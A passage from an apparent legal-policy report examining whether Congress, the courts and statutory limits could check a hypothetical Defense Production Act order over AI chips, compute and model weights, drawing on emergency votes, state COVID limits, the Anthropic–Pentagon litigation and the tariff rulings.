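| Border wall, February–March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it; the House vote to override, 248–181, fell short |
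| Border wall, September 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Trump vetoed it; the Senate vote to override, 53–36, fell short |
| COVID-19, February–March 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Joe Biden signed it |
| Energy, February 2025 | No vote | 47–52 | The resolution failed |
| Tariffs on Canada, April 2025 | No vote | 51–48 | The House did not take it up |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2025 | No vote | 49–49 | The resolution failed on a tie |
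| Tariffs on Brazil, October 2025 | No vote | 52–48 | The House did not take it up |
| Tariffs on Canada, October 2025 | No vote | 50–46 | The House did not take it up |
| Worldwide tariffs, October 2025 | No vote | 51–47 | The House did not take it up |

The COVID-19 resolution was the first to end an emergency under the Act, but it changed little. Biden signed it on 10 April 2023, having already said that the emergency would end on 11 May. The Senate had voted twice in 2022 to end the emergency, but the House, which Biden's party then controlled, did not act.

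If members had voted the same way under a 30-day approval rule, the wall emergency would have lapsed in March 2019, about a month after it began. The Senate would have approved the energy emergency, which is the closest to the example order because it concerned industrial supply and directed agencies to recommend uses of the Defense Production Act (DPA). The April 2025 vote on worldwide tariffs was a tie, which the vice president could have broken in the president's favour.

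But members might have voted differently under an approval rule. A senator who knows the president will veto a resolution to end an emergency can vote for it to register an objection, without being responsible for what follows. Some of the 12 Republican senators who opposed the wall emergency in March 2019 might have hesitated if their votes would have stopped it. The table therefore probably overstates how often an approval rule would have ended an emergency.

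### How the House stopped the clock

The House avoided voting on tariffs in 2025 by changing how it counted days. In March its Republican leaders added a sentence to the rule for debating a government funding bill. Under that sentence, no remaining day of the 2025 session counted as a "calendar day" for resolutions to end the tariff emergencies of 1 February, which covered Canada, Mexico and China. The committee's 15-day deadline for acting on those resolutions therefore never arrived.

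A second rule, in April, did the same for the worldwide tariffs. In September the House voted 213 to 211 to extend the freeze to the end of January 2026. House leaders tried to extend it again in February, but three Republicans joined the Democrats and the attempt failed 214 to 217. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. Nine days later, before Congress had finished considering the matter, the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs.

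Stopping the clock was legal because the Constitution lets each house make its own rules, and the NEA's text confirms that either house may change the timetable. The reformers' package would let any member force a vote, but no statute can guarantee a vote that a majority of either house wants to avoid.

Under an approval rule, though, postponing a vote would hurt the president, because a House rule can delay the House's own deadlines but cannot extend an emergency that a statute ends on day 30. Leaders who wanted to help the president would have to hold the vote and win it, while opposing leaders could refuse to hold one and so end an emergency that most members supported. People who fear tight limits in an AI crisis have good reason to worry about this.

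### Approval rules that presidents have escaped

The United States already has an approval rule for war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" after 60 days, or 90 if the withdrawal needs more time, unless Congress authorises them to stay. In 2011 Barack Obama kept American forces in the air campaign over Libya past the deadline without authorisation. His administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, because American forces were mostly supporting allies and faced little danger.

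On 24 June that year, the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the campaign and 238 to 180 against a bill to restrict its funds. American forces stayed until the campaign ended in October.

This weakens Bruce Ackerman's hope that everyone would recognise a missed vote as a breach of the law. Obama did not admit to missing a deadline, and officials who kept working could accept his lawyers' view that the time limit had never started to run. An AI statute could reduce this risk by starting the time limit on the date of a signed order, which is harder to reinterpret than a word like "hostilities". It would still have to cover orders that the government called something else.

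Title III of the DPA also has an approval rule, which requires an act of Congress before purchases and subsidies above $50 million. But the president can waive it during a national emergency, or after determining that a shortage would severely impair national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents have used the waiver "with some regularity". Biden used it in February 2023 for certain supply-chain capabilities, and Trump used it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026.

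The first ground for a waiver is an especially weak limit. A national emergency has been in force continuously since 1979, when Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran that later presidents have kept renewing. Read literally, the statute therefore always allows a waiver, even if the emergency has nothing to do with the purchase.

In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and become its largest shareholder. According to the company's filings, the department was acting under section 303, the part of Title III that contains the $50 million rule. Section 303 does not expressly mention buying shares, and some members of Congress asked for more information about the deal's legal basis after the executive had already agreed to it.

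### The DPA Modernization Act

The DPA Modernization Act, which the House Financial Services Committee approved in April 2026, would change several of these rules. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as limiting Title I to emergencies and disasters. On that reading, the president could not issue the example order unless there were an emergency or disaster.

The bill's text is narrower than that. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds the new condition to a subsection about controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". Under that wording, an ordinary priority order would still not require an emergency. The condition might cover the first part of the example order, because reserving a dominant chip maker's whole output would affect every other buyer. The condition would be much harder to apply to one cloud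 company's cluster or three developers' weights.

Even where the condition applies, the president can meet it alone by declaring an emergency. An earlier emergency might be enough if the order could plausibly be said to "address" it. The emergency over cyberattacks that Obama declared in 2015 would be an obvious one to use for an order about securing model weights. Congress could then use the National Emergencies Act (NEA) to force a vote on ending the emergency, but the president could veto the resolution. The bill would in effect extend the disapproval rule to part of Title I.

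The bill would also limit controls on civilian distribution to one year. The president could extend them for up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that the extension was essential to national defence. The controls could therefore last about 18 months without a vote in Congress.

Some less noticed changes would help the programme office. The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Agencies could also "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies under Title I. They might waive the Commerce Department's rule that a company can reject an order for something it does not supply. That rule is among a developer's better defences against handing over its weights. However, the president would have to consider an order "necessary", whereas the present Act also allows orders that are "appropriate".

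In Title III, the bill would remove the requirement for an act of Congress and the president's power to waive it. Instead, the government would have to notify two committees before spending more than $100 million on a shortfall, and no one could waive that requirement. A member of the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials, would make the determinations that the president makes now. This would add little independence, because the officials in charge would include the treasury secretary and the budget director, whom the president can dismiss.

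The committee could have kept the vote and removed only the waiver, though supporters can fairly argue that a notice the president must give is more useful than a vote the president can always skip. All 41 members who voted chose to give up the vote, at a time when there was no emergency. They were probably thinking more about minerals and munitions than AI, but their choice still suggests that Congress has little interest in approving the executive's industrial decisions one by one.

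Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) shows that its sponsor, the Republican Warren Davidson, proposed adding the full text in June. The DPA came up on the House floor in an amendment from French Hill, who chairs the Financial Services Committee. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes Hill's amendment as reauthorising the DPA and mentions none of the reforms, so the amendment may have done little more than change the expiry date.

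The House adopted Hill's amendment by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. The amendment was part of a package of more than fifty, which also covered unrelated subjects such as the name of a warship and the treatment of babies with flattened skulls. The rules allowed at most 40 minutes of debate on the whole package, which left members almost no time to discuss how a president might use the DPA on AI companies.

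The House then passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Picon (2026), in *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*, reported that most Democrats had turned against it over spending on the war with Iran, and that it faced trouble in the Senate for the same reason. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's version. Negotiators had not settled the final text by 18 November.

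### Bills that would require approval

Two bills would amend the NEA to require congressional approval for an emergency to continue. Senator Mike Lee introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act in 2019, after the dispute over the border wall. It would end an emergency after 30 days unless both houses approved it, and would require another vote for each further year. Senator Rand Paul's REPUBLIC Act takes a similar approach. Neither has become law, though committees in both houses have supported such a rule.

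Neither bill would apply to an order under Title I of the current DPA. The ARTICLE ONE Act would also keep the present rules for emergencies that rest only on IEEPA, so ordinary foreign sanctions would not face a monthly deadline. Combining either bill with the DPA Modernization Act would partly close the gap, because an order that required a declared emergency would then need Congress's approval within 30 days. Under the present wording, this would cover only controls on civilian distribution.

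In 2020 Paul also sponsored a bill to repeal section 706 of the Communications Act, which gives the president emergency power over radio and wire facilities. Repeal is simpler than an approval rule and doesn't require anyone to win a vote during a crisis. It suits a power that Congress expects no president to need, but most members don't see the DPA that way.

### What happened in the states

Several state legislatures restricted their governors' emergency powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their experience is the best American evidence on approval rules, because some of these rules took effect before the emergency ended.

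In June 2020 Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end the governor's COVID-19 emergency, but in a ruling similar to *Chadha*, the state's Supreme Court held that the governor could veto the resolution. Voters amended the state constitution in May 2021 so that a disaster emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one sooner without the governor's consent. The legislature ended the COVID-19 emergency within weeks. In August it let lapse an opioid addiction emergency that the governor had been renewing since 2018.

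The 21-day limit did not prevent a quick response to a later disaster. When a fire brought down part of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia in June 2023, the governor declared an emergency, and the state reopened the road in 12 days. This is only one case, and rebuilding a road is simpler than containing an AI system, but it suggests that a president could do a great deal before a first vote.

In 2021, Kentucky legislators overrode a veto to limit the governor's emergency orders to 30 days. The governor challenged the law, and it took full effect only after the state's Supreme Court ruled against him that August. At a special session in September, legislators extended the emergency until January but cancelled the statewide mask requirement for schools, accepting that there was an emergency while rejecting one of the measures. In March 2022, they overrode another veto to end the emergency, and poorer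 households lost extra federal food aid that depended on a declared emergency.

Wisconsin's governor tried to get around a 60-day limit by declaring new emergencies over the same pandemic. When the legislature revoked one in February 2021, he declared another the same day. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him 4–3 at the end of March. The case supports banning reissued orders, as the reformers' package does, though a court may take months to enforce such a ban.

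Michigan's legislature refused to extend the emergency at the end of April 2020, but the governor continued it under a 1945 statute that had no time limit. The state's Supreme Court struck down that statute in October.

These states show that legislatures will refuse a governor during a real crisis, contrary to what the strongest sceptics would predict. But all four had a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature, so they are weak evidence of what legislators do when their own party holds the executive. The House's behaviour over tariffs in 2025 suggests that many will try to avoid voting.

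An approval rule is therefore likely to matter most when the president's opponents control at least one house of Congress, as they did for about 32 of the 46 years from 1981 through 2026.

### The example order under both rules

If a president signed the example order under Title I today, neither rule would apply. Unlike the members who opposed the border wall, opponents would have no resolution with a guaranteed timetable. They would need an ordinary bill, which committee chairs could ignore and senators could filibuster, and then two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

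A disapproval rule would let opponents of the order force a Senate debate within about three weeks. The vote might embarrass the president or persuade a few companies to resist. Ending the order over a veto would still take at least 67 senators if all 100 voted. Since 2019, only the vote to end the COVID-19 emergency has come near that number, and the president had already agreed to sign that resolution.

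Under an approval rule, the outcome would depend largely on what had caused the emergency. After a visible attack, Congress would almost certainly approve. It authorised military force three days after the September 2001 attacks, by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. Congress would be less likely to approve an order based on a rival country's progress in AI, because members could disagree about how far ahead the rival was, and the chip maker's other customers would be lobbying them. Such an order would probably still pass if the president's party held both houses, but otherwise the president would have to bargain for votes.

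Bargaining over an order's terms could matter more than a flat refusal. Congress might agree to reserve the chips and the cluster but refuse to put the three developers' weights under one office, much as Kentucky's legislators kept the emergency and dropped the mask requirement. The statute would have to let Congress approve an order in part. If members could only accept or reject the whole order, many who disliked the transfer of weights would accept the order to reserve the chips.

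Congress would also have to vote on copying the weights before the transfer, because nobody can undo the copying. The president could start the programme's other two parts at once, and in a race lasting months, waiting a few days for this vote would do little harm.

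## Whether courts stop national-security orders in time

A developer that received the example order could sue the same day without waiting for Congress, and a single judge could block the transfer of its weights within hours. American courts have stopped several national-security orders, including a president's seizure of the steel industry. But they have usually taken weeks or months, and higher courts have often let the orders stay in effect in the meantime.

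### What a challenger must show

Courts avoid giving orders to the president personally, so the company would sue the officials who carry out the order. The company must show that the order injures it, which is easy for a developer about to lose control of its weights. The Defense Production Act (DPA) has no special procedure for a firm to challenge a Title I order, though section 706 lets the government ask a district court for an injunction against a firm that disobeys.

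The company would first ask for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until the judge can hear both sides properly. In an extreme case, a judge can grant one without hearing the government, but that order lasts at most 14 days and can be extended once for the same length, or for longer if the government agrees. The company would next ask for a preliminary injunction, which can last until the final judgment. The government can appeal an injunction and ask a higher court for a stay, which suspends the injunction during the appeal.

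Before granting either kind of relief, a judge considers how likely the company is to win, whether it will suffer harm that can't be repaired later, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. Copying a developer's model weights is a better example of irreparable harm than lost chip sales, although the government might argue that it could compensate the developer for its trade secrets.

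A victory might protect only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone affected by a policy. Each of the three developers should therefore join the lawsuit or bring its own.

### Where judges defer

Judges defer to the president most on whether an emergency exists. They have almost never overruled a president's finding that a threat exists, and Title I depends on the president's own judgement. A developer that argued only that the threat was exaggerated would probably lose.

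Judges defer less to the executive on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told them to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation. But Congress can expressly leave a decision to the executive, as it did in Title I by letting the president choose the conditions of an allocation order.

Judges' deference to the government over whether to block an order may matter most in the first month. A judge can think a company has a good case and still refuse to stop an order because stopping it would interfere with the military. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the navy's use of sonar in training without deciding whether the navy had broken environmental law. The majority thought the need for realistic training clearly outweighed the possible harm to whales.

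### The steel seizure of 1952

In the spring of 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea, and its steelworkers planned to strike on 9 April. On the evening of 8 April Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night to ask for a restraining order. Another judge heard them the next day and refused.

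On 29 April a third judge, David Pine, ruled that the seizure was illegal. Pine issued an injunction the next day, and the appeals court suspended it within hours. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 and 13 May, and ruled against Truman by 6 votes to 3 on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. The workers then struck for more than seven weeks, and the disaster at the front that the administration had warned of did not happen.

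The case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, is the most famous American ruling against emergency power. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had authorised Truman's seizure. The DPA then still allowed the government to requisition property, but its lawyers had called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to allow such seizures in labour disputes.

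Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. Presidential power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome depends on circumstances.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then at its "lowest ebb".

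Jackson put the steel seizure in his third category, where a president acts against the will of Congress. A president who signed the example order would cite Title I and claim to be in the first category, where Congress has authorized the action, so *Youngstown* would help the companies less than its fame suggests. But if Congress had forbidden the pooling of weights, that part of the order would fall into the third category. This is a strong reason to write limits into statute even if judges are inclined to defer.

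### Cases in which the courts deferred

In 1942 the army ordered people of Japanese descent to leave much of the West Coast. Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, stayed and was convicted. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3 in December 1944, accepting the military's claim that it could not quickly separate loyal people from disloyal ones. A federal judge threw out the conviction in 1983 because government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the military's case.

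On the same day as *Korematsu*, the Court ruled that the government could not keep detaining Mitsuye Endo, a citizen it admitted was loyal. Endo had gone to court 29 months earlier, in July 1942.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) was much faster. To free American hostages in Iran, the United States had agreed to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to an international tribunal. An engineering firm challenged this arrangement. Because the government had promised to transfer Iranian assets by 19 July, the Supreme Court heard the case on 24 June and decided it on 2 July. It found no statute that specifically let the president suspend the lawsuits, but upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. A court that hurries to meet the government's deadline may also be more willing to rule in the government's favor.

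### How war affects the Supreme Court

Famous cases are a poor guide to what courts usually do. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho, King and Segal, 2005) therefore compared the Court's wartime and peacetime decisions in otherwise similar civil rights and liberties cases since 1941. During wars and other international crises, the justices were substantially more likely to rule against people who claimed that the government had violated their rights.

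Surprisingly, this was true only of cases unrelated to the war, and the study found no evidence that war changed the outcome of cases directly related to it. The study suggests that in war-related cases the justices stop weighing rights against security and ask whether Congress and the president have both approved the policy. If that is right, a developer would do better to argue that Congress never authorised the transfer of weights than that the transfer violates its rights.

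The result for war-related cases is weaker because there are far fewer of them, so the study could easily have missed an effect. The Supreme Court also chooses most of its cases, and may avoid those that would require it to confront a wartime president. The study measured only who won, so it doesn't show how long litigants waited for a ruling.

### The ruling against the tariffs

The tariffs that Donald Trump imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) show how much the wait for a ruling can matter. The first took effect on Chinese goods on 4 February 2025, and a 10 per cent tariff on goods from most countries followed on 5 April. Several small businesses sued on 14 April in the Court of International Trade, a specialised federal court, which ruled against the tariffs on 28 May.

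An appeals court suspended that ruling the next day. On 29 August it agreed by 7 votes to 4 that the tariffs were unlawful, but left them in force while the government appealed to the Supreme Court. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. By then the worldwide tariffs had run for 321 days, including 268 after the first court found them unlawful. Trump soon imposed new tariffs under other statutes.

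All six justices in the majority agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation of the statute was enough. The ruling did not depend on whether the emergencies were real.

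A developer fighting a DPA order therefore could not count on a majority to apply the major questions doctrine. It might still find one, because Brett Kavanaugh's dissent objected to using the doctrine in foreign affairs, and the example order mostly concerns American companies. An argument from the statute's ordinary meaning is less promising. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, but Title I of the DPA expressly mentions allocating services and facilities. Lawyers disagree about how far that reaches into AI.

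### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, are the best recent evidence of how courts treat an AI company in such a dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

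The fullest account of what followed is in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from its contracts on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

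Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon did not carry out the DPA threat.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under section 3252 of the military code, which concerns national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to Lawfare, no American company was known to have been designated under either statute before, and no court had interpreted them. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that FASCSA challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,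 and must be filed within 60 days. Anthropic sued in the D.C. Circuit and in a California district court on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation for the time being | Preliminary injunction |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the FASCSA designation | Harm to the military outweighed Anthropic's financial loss |
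| 27 August | California district court | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims | Retaliation for speech, lack of notice, and violation of section 3252 |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit, 2–1 | Upheld the FASCSA designation | The statute does not require hostile intent |

The April order is an example of deference over the remedy. The judges acknowledged that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they did not try to predict who would win. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes them weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. The judges did speed up the case and heard it on 19 May.

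In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the government deserved deference on national security but still examined its evidence. The whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo, written after Hegseth had announced the decision. In it, an official warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here."

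Judge Lin of the Northern District of California concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The court also found that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms, and that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to reply. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies.

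Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, agreed that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable argument for changing suppliers, but a much weaker one for telling every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic, an order for which the government conceded it had no statutory basis.

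A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under FASCSA. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On free speech, the court attributed the designation to Anthropic's rejection of contract terms, not its public statements (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

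The main dispute was over the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilful control, so Anthropic's motive did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn FASCSA into a means of coercing suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

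The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while FASCSA covers "any person" and includes the broader word "manipulate". But the courts also examined the government's reasons differently. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that judges should defer to real expertise but not to reasons officials invented afterwards. This rule is sensible, but a judge may need months of evidence to tell the two apart.

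On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. While the case continues, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

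### How Congress could design court review

Congress could set a deadline for the ruling, as it did in section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. When a company challenges an order to assist with surveillance under that section, a judge generally has to rule within 30 days. A shorter deadline would suit orders involving model weights, but a judge who has only a few days may defer to the government for lack of time to test the evidence. Congress would also have to specify what happens if the court misses the deadline, because the government would benefit from delay if the order then took effect.

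An **automatic stay** would suspend the order as soon as a company sued. If the stay covered the whole example order, any one company could delay the response to a real emergency. Congress could limit the stay to the copying of weights and let the chip and hosting orders proceed. Congress would also have to restrict appeals courts, since they suspended the first rulings against both the steel seizure and the tariffs. The July FRONTIER Act instead keeps its provisional halts in force during a lawsuit, which is easier to defend because a developer can restart a model.

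A specialised court could have secure facilities and judges who understand AI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has secure facilities and long experience with secret evidence, but it hears mainly from the government and has approved nearly all the surveillance applications it has received. Sending every case to one court could also make early relief harder to get. Anthropic won early relief only because it could sue in two places, and the D.C. Circuit, which hears all FASCSA challenges, refused to suspend the designation.

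Lawyers with security clearances (**cleared counsel**) could respond to evidence that the government wants to keep secret. The California case is a good argument for them. The Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of Anthropic's technology, which the company could easily have corrected. Anthropic could correct it in court because the government had filed its whole record publicly. If the programme office justified the example order in a sealed filing, the developer would need a cleared lawyer and a cleared engineer to find a similar mistake.

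Congress also has to decide who may sue. The five companies might all obey the order rather than sue, particularly if they wanted other government contracts. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. Congress could expressly let the chip maker's displaced customers sue, because the order would cost them money. It could not let every citizen sue, because the Constitution requires a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury.

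Finally, Congress could make the government prove that an order is necessary. In June 1971, the government had to justify its attempt to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against it 15 days after the first restraining order. For model weights, the statute could require evidence that nothing less than copying them would work. Section 3252 already requires a written finding that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Lin faulted the Pentagon because nothing in the record showed which measures it had considered.

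Some of these protections can disappear if the executive is allowed to declare a matter urgent. FASCSA normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but the Pentagon used a shortened procedure for urgent national-security cases. A similar exception in an AI statute would probably apply to the example order from the start.

### The delays applied to the example order

These cases give a rough idea of how long the companies might wait. The days in the table run from the date of the order or, for the tariffs, from the date they took effect.

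| Measure | First ruling on whether to halt it | Later ruling | In force between the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | Day 1: the judge refused | Day 55: the Supreme Court ended it | Yes; an appeals court suspended an injunction within hours |
| Worldwide tariffs, 2025 | Day 53: unlawful | Day 321: the Supreme Court ended them | Yes, because of a stay |
| Orders against Anthropic, California case, 2026 | Day 27: blocked | Day 181: unlawful | No; the government did not seek an emergency stay |
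| FASCSA designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Day 36: the court refused to suspend it | Day 206: upheld | Yes |

The chip maker and the cloud company would benefit even from a slow court victory. They would lose less than two months of business on the steel timetable, but more than ten months on the tariff timetable, long enough for the programme to train a new model on the cluster. A vote of Congress on day 30 would come before all the later rulings in the table, so a rule requiring Congress's approval would probably end an unjustified chip order sooner than a lawsuit would.

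The developers have much less time, because copying a model's weights to the cluster might take hours, or a few days if the programme office had to do a security check first. Anthropic waited ten days to sue over the February orders, and the California judge blocked them 17 days after that. A developer on the same schedule would win its injunction weeks after the programme office had a copy. To prevent the copying, it would need a restraining order on the first day, which the judge in the steel companies' case refused to grant.

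A developer could also refuse to hand over its weights and make the government go to court. Yahoo did something similar in 2007, when it rejected secret orders to help with surveillance under a forerunner of section 702. The government had to ask the surveillance court to enforce the orders. Yahoo avoided complying for about six months, until May 2008, after it had lost and the government had sought fines of $250,000 a day. A developer that tried this against a DPA order would risk prosecution, so Congress would have to protect firms that withhold their weights while a judge decides.

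## Whether the government can switch to another power or to pressure

A developer that wins its lawsuit stops only one order under one statute. The president could then issue a similar order under another statute (substitution), and officials could also seek the same cooperation through contracts, threats and favours, which need no order (pressure). Sceptics expect legal limits to achieve little because the executive can always move to another power. The tariffs are a good test of this claim because the administration badly wanted to replace the power it lost on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

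### What replaced the emergency tariffs

Four days after the ruling, Trump had a 10 per cent tariff in force under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows tariffs of at most 15 per cent for at most 150 days, unless Congress extends that period. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, estimated that about 62 per cent of imports would be exempt. In May the Court of International Trade ruled 2 to 1 that these tariffs were unlawful too. The government appealed, and the tariffs were still in place when the 150 days ran out in July.

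By then the administration had a replacement ready. In March it had opened an investigation under section 301 of the same act into foreign goods made with forced labour, and the resulting tariffs took effect the day the old ones expired, according to American Action Forum's *The Shipment*. In November it proposed more section 301 tariffs, over excess factory capacity in 14 trading partners (Almazora, 2026, *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*).

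| Statute | Start | Steps required first | Rate | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | February and April 2025 | A declared emergency | 10 to 50 per cent in the worldwide tariffs as announced | None, if the president renews the emergency each year |
| Section 122 | 24 February 2026 | A proclamation | 10 per cent | 150 days |
| Section 301, forced labour | 24 July 2026 | An investigation and a report | 10 to 12.5 per cent | None |
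| Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, Canada | Summer 2026 | A finding of discrimination against US commerce | 50 per cent on a small share of imports | None |
| Section 301, excess capacity | Perhaps January 2027 | An eight-month investigation, public comments and a hearing | Up to 20 per cent for China | None |

The July tariffs were much weaker than the ones they replaced. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Section 301 & 338 Tariffs* estimated that the section 301 and 338 tariffs would bring in less than 60 per cent of the revenue lost through the ruling. Digital Policy Alert (2026) found that, excluding China and Brazil, the full rate applied to only 17 per cent of the imports covered by the forced-labour tariffs. Some of that gap already existed under the IEEPA tariffs, whose exemptions the new tariffs largely copied.

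The November proposals would close most of the gap. The Korean news article *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망* (정, 2026) cites estimates from Yale's Budget Lab that the average tariff rate was 13.8 per cent just before the ruling and 11.2 per cent in late November, and would rise to 13.9 per cent under the new plan. CRFB expects all the replacements together to recover about 80 per cent of the lost revenue.

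If the new tariffs start in January, the ruling will have held the average rate down for about 11 months. Importers also got refunds equal to nearly half of the tariff revenue for fiscal year 2026, according to the Chinese outlet Caixin's *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026).

The president also had to act more slowly. Trump announced the worldwide IEEPA tariffs on 2 April 2025 and began collecting them three days later, while the forced-labour tariffs took about four months to prepare. The slower procedure also produces a written record that opponents can challenge. In October a group of small businesses argued in the trade court that the report behind the forced-labour tariffs does not meet the statute's requirements, according to Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*.

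Sceptics are therefore mostly right about where tariffs ended up, but the limit did cause a delay of 11 months. A similar delay would matter more in AI, because in that time a rival developer could release several new models and the emergency could pass.

### Other statutes for the example order

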